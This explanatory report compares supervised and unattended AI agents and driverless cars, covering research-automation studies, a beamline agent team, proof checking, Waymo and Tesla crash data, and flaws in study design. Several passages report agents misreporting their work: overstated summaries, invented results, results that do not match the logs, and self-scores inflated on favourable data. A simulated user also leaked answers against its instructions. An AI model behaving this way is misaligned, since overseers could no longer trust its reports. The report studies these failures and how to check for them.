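A clear goal is not always enough for AI models to match human researchers. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human method that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

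Fable 5's result may understate what such a model could do, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues note. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent one. The first two models' write-ups also overstated their achievements, which would have misled a research manager who read only the summaries.

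OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

The last section's rule for trying a model first shows why that spread matters to a researcher deciding what to hand over. Handing over a three-hour task saves time only if checking the result takes less than 142 minutes at a success rate of 79 percent, 83 minutes at 46 percent or 45 minutes at 25 percent. These limits leave out the agent's running time. The agents also cost money to run. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace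 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that some used as much as $23,000.

The 46 percent covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so it doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's research agents could do alone. The rise since March could reflect better models, or researchers who had learned which tasks to keep. The low figure for inference code suggests that agents don't necessarily do well even when a machine can check the work. Automated tests can reveal that such code is slow or produces the wrong output without showing the agent how to fix it.

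People remained involved in longer tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over a recent six-month period, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This figure covers only successful tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the 46 percent. It is unclear how much extra science the agents produced, because experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the computing power available to run them had also grown substantially.

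### Choosing what a model learns from

*PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared guided agents with unguided ones, which neither Epoch AI nor OpenAI did. It covered one step of AI research, choosing the examples from which a language model learns new skills. An agent searched the Hugging Face site for examples in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming, and picked up to 40,000 of them. A fixed program then trained a small model on them, and the agent saw how the model did on practice tests before choosing again. This went on for five rounds. The final scores came from tests that the agent never saw.

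In the guided version, the agent still found and downloaded the examples, but a person reviewed them and chose which to use. The table shows the final scores averaged over the five subjects.

| Model trained | Before training | Best agent alone | Person choosing the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 46.9 | 46.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 26.9 | 32.2 | 39.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 38.5 | 38.7 | 39.7 |

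Wang and colleagues conclude that human supervision matched or beat the strongest agent on every model. This is fair if scoring 0.3 points lower on Qwen counts as a match. Individual subject scores typically varied by one to three points when the researchers repeated the training, so the differences for Qwen and Olmo could easily be due to chance.

The Ministral result is too large for that, but about nine-tenths of the gap comes from mathematics, where the model scored 65.7 with the person's choices and 34.6 with the agent's. In science, all three models scored lower with the person's choices than with the agent's, and two of them scored lower than they had before any training.

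The agents may have struggled with mathematics because they picked examples with short answers. The experiment limited the total amount of text in each round, so shorter answers let an agent fit in more examples. But these models solved problems by writing out long chains of reasoning, and the short examples taught them to stop. In one run with Olmo, the mathematics score fell by 20 points in the first round and recovered when the agent switched to longer solutions.

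The agent learned of the mistake only from a test score after training. Someone who read a few of the examples could have spotted the short answers beforehand. In 49 of the 50 rounds that Wang and colleagues logged, the agents did not open any complete examples. Wang and colleagues do not show that reading the examples improved the person's choices, but if it did, telling the agents to read a sample might achieve much of the same gain. They also compare scores but not hours, so it is unclear how much time the person spent helping.

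### Errors at an X-ray beamline

An agent has fewer chances to learn from a bad score in a laboratory experiment, because instrument time is scarce and a measurement can alter the sample. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026), one scientist worked with a team of Claude agents at Brookhaven National Laboratory for more than 50 hours over three sessions. They studied films of tiny crystals, some of them rod-shaped. An X-ray beam passes through one spot on the film and scatters in a pattern that reveals how the crystals there are packed. A statistical program then predicts the rest of the film and picks the next spot to measure.

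The scientist set the goals and could change them at any time. A lead agent turned these goals into tasks for four specialist agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the patterns, steered the measurements and displayed the results. Setup took about two hours per session, compared with about six previously for an ordinary automated experiment at the same beamline. Such experiments usually need three experts.

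Luthra and colleagues then used AI to go through every message and trace 392 errors, from wrong file names to faulty analysis.

| Participant | Errors introduced | Errors caught | Fixes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 57 | 1 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 176 | 74 |
| Four specialist agents | 145 | 159 | 70 |
| Source unclear | 36 | – | – |

The remaining 247 errors either needed no repair, because only a mistaken belief had to change, or had no separate message reporting one.

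The agents caught most of the errors, including 19 of the scientist's 21, one of which was a value wrong by a factor of ten. The scientist wrote less than 1 percent of the text but caught 55 of the errors that came from other sources, or about 15 percent. The scientist caught many of these by looking at the results. For example, the scientist had asked for measurements as close together as 0.01 millimetres, and the lead agent confirmed that setting, but the scientist saw on the live map that the points still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres. An agent then found the fault in the program. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted toward the wrong crystal arrangement, and that the analysis had assigned directions to spots with no valid signal.

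Like Bainbridge's plant operators, the scientist could often judge only whether the results looked acceptable. That was useful here because the scientist was good at seeing when a picture made no physical sense, which complemented the agents' skill at checking code and records.

These figures include only errors that someone caught, so they are not detection rates. They also give a typo the same weight as a ruined measurement. A human annotator checked samples of the AI's longer reconstructions, which link an error or decision to the people and agents involved, and confirmed only 62 to 86 percent of them, depending on the sample. No session ran without the scientist for comparison, so some of the 55 errors might have come to light anyway. The study also covered only one scientist at one instrument, and a less attentive or less expert person might have caught far fewer.

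### Checking what agents report

Someone who receives only the finished paper is less able to detect failures than a scientist watching live measurements, because a flawed paper can look fine, just as code with silent defects can. Luthra and colleagues cite research by Luo and colleagues, who found that failures in AI-run studies were often hard to detect from the paper alone and much easier to find with the code and a full record of the work. They also cite Kim and colleagues, who found that most papers by advanced agents on open research problems reported results that did not match the logs.

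Kirgis and colleagues, however, found no such misreporting in their agents' final papers. Subordinate agents had invented or misstated results five times, but the lead agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five.

Much of this checking doesn't need a person. Zhong and colleagues found that agents inflated their results when they scored their own work, for example by testing on a favourable part of the data. The researchers had a separate agent score each result on data set aside for the purpose, and another agent audit how it was produced. These checks can establish whether a number is real, but not whether the experiment was worth running or whether the number means what the paper says it means, which is what the experts in Kirgis and colleagues' study objected to.

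### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a machine can check the entire argument, and AI working alone has produced major results. One concerns 3-SAT, a basic problem in computer science. The problem is to decide whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With *n* variables there are 2^*n* combinations to try, or about 10^30 when *n* is 100. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method's worst-case running time still grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*), for some constant *c* above zero. Researchers had built many results on that assumption.

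The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which rules out solving 3-SAT in 2^o(n) time, is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that becomes an ever smaller fraction of *n* as *n* grows. For example, √*n* is a tenth of *n* when *n* is 100 and a hundredth when *n* is 10,000. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Ten days later, OpenAI released its own AI refutation with a proof checked in Lean, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026).

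Lean is a proof checker. A person or an AI writes the theorem, the definitions and every step of the argument in a formal language, and Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A proof covers every case to which the theorem applies, whereas a test of ordinary code covers only the cases somebody thought to try. Unless Lean itself has a fault, a proof it accepts establishes the formal statement, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

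Automatic proof checking reduces the expert time needed to use an autonomous AI. Suppose an AI finds a correct proof once in 200 attempts, and an expert needs two days to check each one. Finding the correct proof would take the expert about 400 days. If the AI writes its proofs in Lean, the software rejects the 199 failures, and the expert only has to read the theorem statement. Even an unreliable AI is then worth running unattended, as long as the computing is cheap enough.

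This works only if the checker is nearly perfect. If it wrongly accepted 5 percent of the bad attempts out of 200, it would pass about ten of them along with the good one, and the expert would have to examine them all. AI reviewers of research papers are much less reliable than that, as Agent Laboratory's inflated scores showed. Kirgis and colleagues needed experts to spend days on each review, so they could not have run their agents 200 times and picked out the best paper.

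Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. If the definition of running time counted each guess but not the work done between guesses, a very slow method could qualify as fast, and Lean would accept the proof. A person therefore still has to read the definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Computer scientists had also posed the question about 3-SAT and agreed on what would count as an answer long before any AI attempted it, so the models had a very clear goal. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the original authors supplied the questions too, but nobody could write down in advance what a good answer would look like.

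A valid proof can also be hard to learn from. Within days of OpenAI's refutation, researchers posted simpler proofs of the same result. Lean can confirm that both a long proof and a short one are correct, but people still have to decide which one explains why the result is true.

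## Supervised driver assistance and driverless cars

Someone supervising a car may have only a few seconds to notice and correct a mistake, whereas a mathematician can leave a proof checker running overnight. Driving also has better records than most work, because police, insurers and regulators all count crashes.

### Who has to be ready

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels. A Level 2 system (partial automation) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A Level 4 system does all the driving and needs no human driver within set limits, such as one city in good weather.

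A Level 2 car is a supervised agent. A Level 4 car with nobody at the wheel is close to fully autonomous, since it makes each turn before anyone can review it. The level describes only what the system can do, so a Level 4 car is also a supervised agent when a company tests it with a safety driver aboard.

### Four seconds on a highway

Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 65 miles per hour toward a truck that has stopped 500 feet ahead, and the driver is reading a message. The car sounds a warning, and the driver takes one second to look up, another to find the truck, a third to understand that the truck is not moving and the car is not braking, and a fourth to press the pedal. By then the car has covered 380 feet. Braking to a stop from 65 miles per hour takes about 200 feet, so the car hits the truck at about 40 miles per hour. A driver who was already watching the truck and braked after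 a second and a half would have stopped about 160 feet short of it.

These timings are invented, but a real driver has to go through the same steps. A louder alarm gets the driver's attention sooner but doesn't explain what is wrong. The example is also a favourable case, because the system detected that it needed help. If the system does not recognise the truck as an obstacle, it gives no warning.

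In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. They took between about two and 26 seconds, and reading a magazine made them slower and less predictable. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies found that people respond sooner when the situation is urgent and later when they are holding a device. Such experiments probably underestimate real takeover times, since volunteers expect something to happen. They also usually measure the time until a person touches the controls, which may be before the person understands the situation.

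Drivers pay less attention as they get used to partial automation. In a study published in 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 volunteers for a month. By the end, drivers using partial automation were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. The sample was small, but the result fits Bainbridge's argument about people who monitor reliable machines.

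A safety driver was at the wheel when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Federal investigators found that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised a person crossing the road. The driver had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. Uber had also set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever Uber's own software was driving. An attentive driver would probably have had time to react, so having a safety driver was a sensible precaution, but it failed in this case. The case can't show how often safety drivers fail, because the crashes they prevent leave no accident reports.

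### Crash rates with partial automation

IIHS (2024) describes two studies that tested whether Nissans and BMWs with partial automation crash less than similar cars without it. One, by its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, used insurance claims. In the Nissan Rogue, automatic emergency braking and collision warnings reduced claims for damage to other vehicles by 8 percent, but partial automation did not reduce them further.

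Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then at first found a benefit in police-reported crashes from 17 states. Rogues with partial automation had 62 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, while those with only warnings and emergency braking had 49 percent fewer. To test whether automation explained the extra reduction, Cicchino compared fast roads, where drivers mostly use it, with slow ones, where they seldom do. *Convenience or safety system?* gives the results.

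| Nissan Rogues with partial automation | Limited-access roads | Roads up to 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end crashes, compared with emergency braking alone | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Lane departure crashes, compared with lane departure prevention alone | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

The reductions were no larger on the roads where automation should have helped most, so something else about the cars or their owners probably caused them. Headlights are a good candidate, because Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have decent ones and the reductions were greatest in the dark.

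Neither study had data showing whether the automation was on during a crash, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The cars were also five to 11 years old in 2024, and newer systems may be better. Emergency braking, in which a person drives and the machine steps in during an emergency, cuts front-to-rear crashes by about half, but there is no clear evidence of a further gain from having the machine drive and the person step in.

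### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo, a robotaxi company, has the longest public record of driving with nobody at the wheel. Waymo says its cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. It compares their number of crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
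|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The ranges in the last column are based on those counts and treat the human rate as exact, so the real uncertainty is greater. Waymo also reports 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86 percent fewer that injured cyclists and 82 percent fewer that injured motorcyclists. The reduction in injuries is smallest in front-to-rear crashes, at 48 percent, compared with 96 percent in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

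Waymo's researchers calculated the human crash rate by dividing police-reported crashes by the estimated miles people drive. They excluded freeways, counted only passenger vehicles, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also adjusted for the 32 percent of injury crashes that are not reported to the police, which raises the human injury rate by almost half. Without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The company does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too low for a reliable result.

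Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but it publishes the underlying data, and an outside study supports the overall conclusion. In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Companies with automated cars had to report even trivial scrapes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, whereas people often don't report minor crashes to anyone. So the researchers read 736 crash accounts and judged which a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept 22 percent, including the doubtful cases.

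Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68 percent fewer (confidence interval 60 to 75 percent). The judgements were subjective, but only a very large error would remove a difference of that size. The study is independent, although two of the researchers had previously written guidelines for such comparisons with Waymo staff.

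The size of the gain depends on the benchmark, most clearly in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there, while Teoh and colleagues found 76 percent fewer injury crashes and only 35 percent fewer crashes overall. Waymo compared its cars with people driving in the same dense parts of the city, whereas Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes people would report may also explain some of the difference.

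Comparing insurance claims avoids some of these problems. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles, which found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. The reductions were still 86 and 90 percent when compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, so newer vehicles are unlikely to explain most of Waymo's advantage. Waymo took part in the research.

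### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog USA objects that the average human driver is far too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues agree that a car is not "safe" just because it has a lower crash rate than human drivers. Comparing Waymo with average drivers shows what happens if its cars replace typical traffic, but not whether they drive better than a sober, attentive person. That comparison is harder because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

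Empty cars also affect the injury figures because they have nobody inside to hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes did. Empty miles have a larger effect on the number of crashes per trip. If a Waymo drives two miles for every mile with a passenger, an 82 percent reduction per mile becomes a 64 percent reduction per mile with a passenger, compared with a private car that always carries its driver.

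Waymo's results are also weak evidence about other companies. NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage, and most publish little or none. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing the kinds of crashes that driverless cars and people have. It can therefore include every company that files reports, but it cannot show whether driverless cars or people crash more often.

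### Tesla with and without a person in the front

Tesla sells car owners a supervised system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and also runs robotaxis. The robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human observer in the front seat (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic*, 2025). In September 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers there in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. NHTSA was evaluating the launch a day later (Stanciuc, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*, 2026).

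The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). How good or bad that record is depends on mileage, since eight crashes would be terrible over 50,000 miles but very good over five million. Crash reports also cover very different events. Tesla filed one about a Model Y robotaxi in Dallas that drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and a passenger later said they had sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

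The supervised system has more crashes to study. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog post critical of Tesla, Motorhead (2026) counts 950 crashes with airbag deployment in Teslas using driver assistance from January to September 2026. Such crashes rose 160 percent on highways and 186 percent elsewhere from a year earlier. Motorhead argues they rose faster than mileage, partly because owners now use the system more in cities. Tesla claims the system has far fewer major collisions than human drivers, but Motorhead says the company's methods understate the system's crashes.

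None of this shows whether Tesla's robotaxis became safer or more dangerous without a monitor in the front seat. Owners use the supervised system on all kinds of roads, while the robotaxis serve particular cities. Even comparing robotaxis with and without monitors would require mileage and crash counts for both groups, and the monitored cars probably ran older software. A rise in crashes after the monitors left could also be due to a larger fleet alone.

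### Remote assistance

A driverless car can still get help from people elsewhere. Waymo's cars contact a human agent when they need help interpreting an unusual situation, such as a blocked street. In *remote assistance*, the person answers a question or suggests a route, and the car continues to drive itself. In *remote operation*, the person steers or brakes through a data connection. NHTSA's crash reports do not distinguish between the two, which makes it hard to tell how much of the driving people do.

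Remote operation can introduce human error. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that one of four crash reports Tesla filed in July was for a collision classified as involving a remote operator. Motorhead reports that Tesla's remote operators had intervened in five cases, and questions whether the service should count as Level 4.

Remote assistance is an escalation to a person, but a much less urgent one than a takeover at 65 miles per hour. If the car can slow down or stop safely, the person has time to look around and think. However, someone still has to answer, and a stopped car can block traffic or get hit from behind. Waymo says remote assistance has helped it expand safely, so its 271.3 million miles are a record of software that had human help available.

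### Did removing the driver make the cars safer?

Partial automation has no clear safety benefit, while Waymo's driverless cars crash far less often than human drivers do. This doesn't show that human supervision is the problem, because the cars also differ. A Waymo has laser and radar sensors as well as cameras, relies on detailed maps and stays within areas that the company has prepared. An ordinary Level 2 car has a cheaper system designed to need a driver's help.

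Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, came closer to a fair test by comparing cars only in San Francisco and away from freeways. The automated cars with a safety driver came from Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and Zoox.

| Driving in San Francisco | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
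| Automated cars with a safety driver, 2020–2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Driverless Waymo cars, 2022–2023 | 1.0 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Driverless Cruise cars, 2022–2023 | 0.7 million | 44 | 60.5 |

Cruise's driverless cars crashed about four times as often as the supervised test cars, which suggests that removing the safety driver does not generally make automated cars safer. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

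The comparison is rough. With only 14 crashes, Waymo's true rate could have been anywhere from about eight to 24 per million miles. The supervised cars ran software at different stages of development, and the driverless cars did more of their driving at night. Chen and Shladover considered the samples too small to judge safety. Still, the two driverless companies differed from each other much more than Waymo differed from the supervised cars, so the quality of the system probably mattered more than whether a human supervised it from inside the car.

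The kinds of crashes suggest that safety drivers help. Among the crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered serious enough to report, the automated car struck the other party in one of 41 when only an in-car driver was supervising, and in 11 of 64 when a Waymo was driverless. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. It is what we would expect if safety drivers prevented some crashes, because they can brake before hitting something but can do little about a car approaching from behind. However, the supervised cars came from several companies and may have driven on different streets, and the figures are shares of crashes rather than crash rates.

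Selection also biases the comparison between supervised and driverless miles. California issues permits in stages, first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one and finally for commercial service. A company normally removes the driver once it believes the software is good enough. Driverless miles therefore come mostly from better software, and would look safer than supervised miles even if safety drivers helped prevent crashes.

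A proper test would compare supervised and driverless shifts within one fleet, using the same sensors, software, streets and hours. The company would randomly choose which shifts had a trained safety driver, keep remote assistance the same, and count every crash by the same rules. It would also record each time a driver took over and simulate what the car would have done otherwise. Waymo's published data don't allow even a simple version of this comparison, because the company reports mileage only for driverless operation. Of its 89 crashes that met Teoh and colleagues' standard, 25 happened outside driverless operation, but people outside the company can't calculate a crash rate for those 25 without the mileage.

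The test would also have to be very large. At Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, each group would need about 70 million miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one arrangement halved the risk, and more than 500 million to detect a 20 percent difference. If minor scrapes were counted too and the rate were 14 crashes per million miles, about three million miles per group would be enough to detect a halving, but preventing scrapes is not the main reason for having a safety driver.

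### What applies to other work

Evidence from driving gives other organisations a good reason not to rely on a supervisor who must notice and correct a failure within seconds. An office agent can usually stop and request help when it can't resolve a situation, as a Waymo does. The online shop's agent can hold a refund until someone answers, though this delays the reply. Workers at Taobao also did better when they took over before the customer was upset. An organisation can also reverse the roles, as emergency braking does, by having an employee do the work while software checks for duplicate payments.

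The size of Waymo's safety gain does not carry over to office agents. Waymo's cars perform one narrow task in chosen places, and they are compared with a human average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. An office agent may face a different kind of job every hour, and its output has to compete with the work of a qualified, attentive employee. Failures are also easier to count on the road, because a serious crash is hard to miss. An agent that fills a spreadsheet with invented figures may leave no sign of a mistake, so a company that removes its reviewer could lose its only record of how often the agent is wrong.

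## Errors in comparing supervised and autonomous systems

Companies remove a safety driver once they trust the software, so driverless miles can look safer for reasons unrelated to the driver's absence. The same problem arises whenever someone chooses which tasks an unattended agent gets, and it can reverse the result of a comparison.

### Easier work for the unattended agent

An organisation has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. Its manager sensibly gives most of the easy tasks to an unattended agent and most of the hard ones to a supervised agent. The table shows the expected number of tasks each agent completes.

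| Tasks | Unattended agent | Supervised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 47.5 of 50 (95%) | 9.7 of 10 (97%) |
| Hard | 2.5 of 5 (50%) | 26.3 of 35 (75%) |
| All | 50 of 55 (91%) | 36 of 45 (80%) |

Supervision is better on both kinds of task, but the unattended agent appears to be 11 percentage points better overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. If each agent had done all 100 tasks, the unattended one would have completed 77 and the supervised one about 88.

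Random assignment prevents the problem. Without it, researchers can compare the systems separately on easy and hard tasks, then weight both systems' results by the same mix of tasks, as in the last calculation. This works only if someone recorded the difficulty before the work began and if the labels capture whatever guided the manager's choice. Taobao sent only standard chats to its agent, but labelled the control group's chats by the same rule. Even random assignment can't correct for tasks that people never submit, which was the problem in METR's second trial.

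### Missing baselines and unequal resources

If people score 80 percent on a task, an AI scores 85 and the two together score 83, the combination shows augmentation without synergy. A study with no AI-alone result would report only the three-point gain over people, and a study with no people-alone result would report only the two-point loss from supervision. If the person gives feedback and the agent tries again, a study also needs a group in which the agent retries without feedback. Upwork's experiment did not include one.

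The groups also need the same model. *Magentic-UI* (2025) tested the web-browsing agent from the aquarium-pass study on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require searching, reading files and sometimes writing code. Running on GPT-4o, the agent answered 30.3 percent correctly alone and 42.6 percent with a simulated user to consult. But the simulated user ran on o4-mini, a stronger model, which could explain the whole gain. When the agent itself ran on o4-mini, it scored 42.5 percent without a user, although on a different set of GAIA questions, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

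Differences in tools, information and computing budgets can distort the comparison in the same way. If supervision doubles the amount of computing an agent uses, the fair comparison is with an unattended agent that can use the same amount to check its own work or try again.

### Intermediate measures

A configuration can produce far more code without producing much more released software, so a study should follow the work to its final output. Automatic scores can also fail to measure what matters to users. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The benchmark's check tests whether the agent left the database in exactly the expected state. Participants judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and judged a third of the conversations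 that passed it to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Judging a customer-service task by the customer's satisfaction can give a different result from judging it by the changes made to the database. Neither result is simply correct, since a customer may be pleased with a refund that the company's rules forbid. A supervisor might also improve the service without changing the database, or the reverse, so a study should report both measures.

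### Too many errors and the wrong reviewers

Experimenters plant many errors so that they can measure detection rates with fewer tasks. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, four of each participant's six tasks contained an error. Frequent errors keep reviewers suspicious and leave few correct answers for them to change wrongly. The manager in the earlier refund example slightly lowered accuracy when 5 percent of the agent's decisions were wrong. If two-thirds were wrong, the same manager would raise accuracy from 33 to 72 percent.

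Experimenters can reduce this problem by measuring reviewers' corrections and mistaken changes separately, then calculating the result for a realistic error rate. They should also make errors rare during at least part of the experiment, because reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when there are few to find.

The choice of reviewers can also affect the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias gave experts tasks from their own field. Experts can also show this bias, as the mammogram experiment found, but results from people with no stake in or knowledge of the task probably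 understate what a good reviewer can do. A fair test would recruit people who do the job, train them on the system and reward them both for catching errors and for leaving correct work alone.

### Rare losses and replaced models

An accuracy score can hide a rare large loss, as the first refund example showed, and a small trial may miss the loss entirely. Suppose two configurations differ only in that one makes a $50,000 error once in 10,000 tasks. A trial of 1,000 tasks would have only about a 10 percent chance of including that error, so the two would usually appear equal in accuracy and cost. Researchers should decide beforehand what counts as a serious failure, report such failures separately, and say how many tasks they would need to detect a difference.

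Models also change faster than journals can publish studies of them. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) considered using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the benchmark they were studying, but its developer had already retired it. A newer model changes how well the agent works alone and which errors a supervisor has to catch, so an old result may be wrong about how much supervision helps, or even whether it helps.

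If researchers update an old study by rerunning only the agent-alone group because it needs no people, they compare a new agent alone with an old agent under supervision. This is another case of unequal models. It is better to test two generations of model with the same people and tasks, and to keep the materials so that others can repeat the whole comparison.

### Language models as stand-in supervisors

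When a language model plays the person in a benchmark, the result depends on how closely the stand-in resembles a real supervisor.

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o as the stand-in for the human in three jobs: planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper and analysing data. At each step, the stand-in could answer the agent's question, offer feedback, do some of the work itself, wait or end the task. The table shows results for the best version of the agent, which also ran on GPT-4o. Quality is scored from zero to one, and the last column counts undelivered work as zero.

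| Job | Delivered: alone / with stand-in | Quality if delivered: alone / with stand-in | Quality overall: alone / with stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip | 87% / 74% | 0.59 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.49 |
| Related work | 96% / 97% | 0.58 / 0.66 | 0.56 / 0.64 |
| Data analysis | 99% / 89% | 0.41 / 0.43 | 0.40 / 0.39 |

Shao and colleagues scored only delivered work. Across four models and three jobs, the stand-in was associated with higher quality in 11 of 12 comparisons. If undelivered work is scored as zero, that falls to five of 12. Scoring it as zero is harsh, because work counted as undelivered if the team ran out of its 30 steps, and a real user might have been happy to continue.

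The stand-in also had information that the unattended agent lacked. For trips, the stand-in knew the budget and any special accommodation requirements, and the score depended partly on meeting them. The comparison therefore mixes the value of supervision with the value of knowing what the customer wants. Adding a group in which the unattended agent received the same information at the start would separate the two.

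Shao and colleagues also tested the agent with real people, 50 times for each task. Participants preferred the result they produced with the agent to the one it produced alone in 86 percent of cases for trip planning, 74 percent for data analysis and 66 percent for related-work sections. This is better evidence that collaboration helps, but participants had helped make one of the two results they judged, and the agent working alone had only their initial request.

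*Magentic-UI* describes a second stand-in, which ran on the same model as the agent but had a human-written plan for answering each question. With its help, the agent's score rose from 30.3 to 51.9 percent. The plans often contained the answer, and the stand-in revealed it in about 6 percent of tasks despite instructions not to. It also supplied the final answer in 18 percent of tasks, when the agent had not produced one. A supervisor rarely starts with a worked solution, so the gain is weak evidence for the value of ordinary supervision.

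The paper nevertheless calls its results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. But users may not step in even when they notice a possible problem. One of the 12 people who tried the system saw it looking for aquarium prices outside the official site and decided to trust it anyway.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, had one model play an employee supervising another model. They told some of these employees to keep asking for more work and others to get a correct result cheaply. On software repairs, the persistent employees' agents solved 48.8 percent of tasks and the economical employees' agents solved 48.2 percent. The persistent approach used more than twice as much text. But on hard tasks, the persistent employees' agents solved 39.8 percent and the economical employees' agents solved 25.0 percent. In one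 pair of attempts, both agents' first repairs were wrong. The persistent employee asked whether existing code would still work, which led to a correct repair, while the economical employee accepted the faulty repair.

This demonstration is useful because it shows that extra checks can waste effort on average and still matter on difficult work. It doesn't measure what supervision adds, because its main comparison doesn't include an unattended agent. It also describes supervisors who follow an instruction to keep checking, but telling a bored employee to stay alert may achieve very little.

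Direct comparisons confirm that simulated customers behave differently from human ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that the same agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with human customers and in up to 77.8 percent with simulated ones. The simulated customers were more cooperative and supplied more details at once. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer that volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it, so the agent does not have to work out what information it needs.

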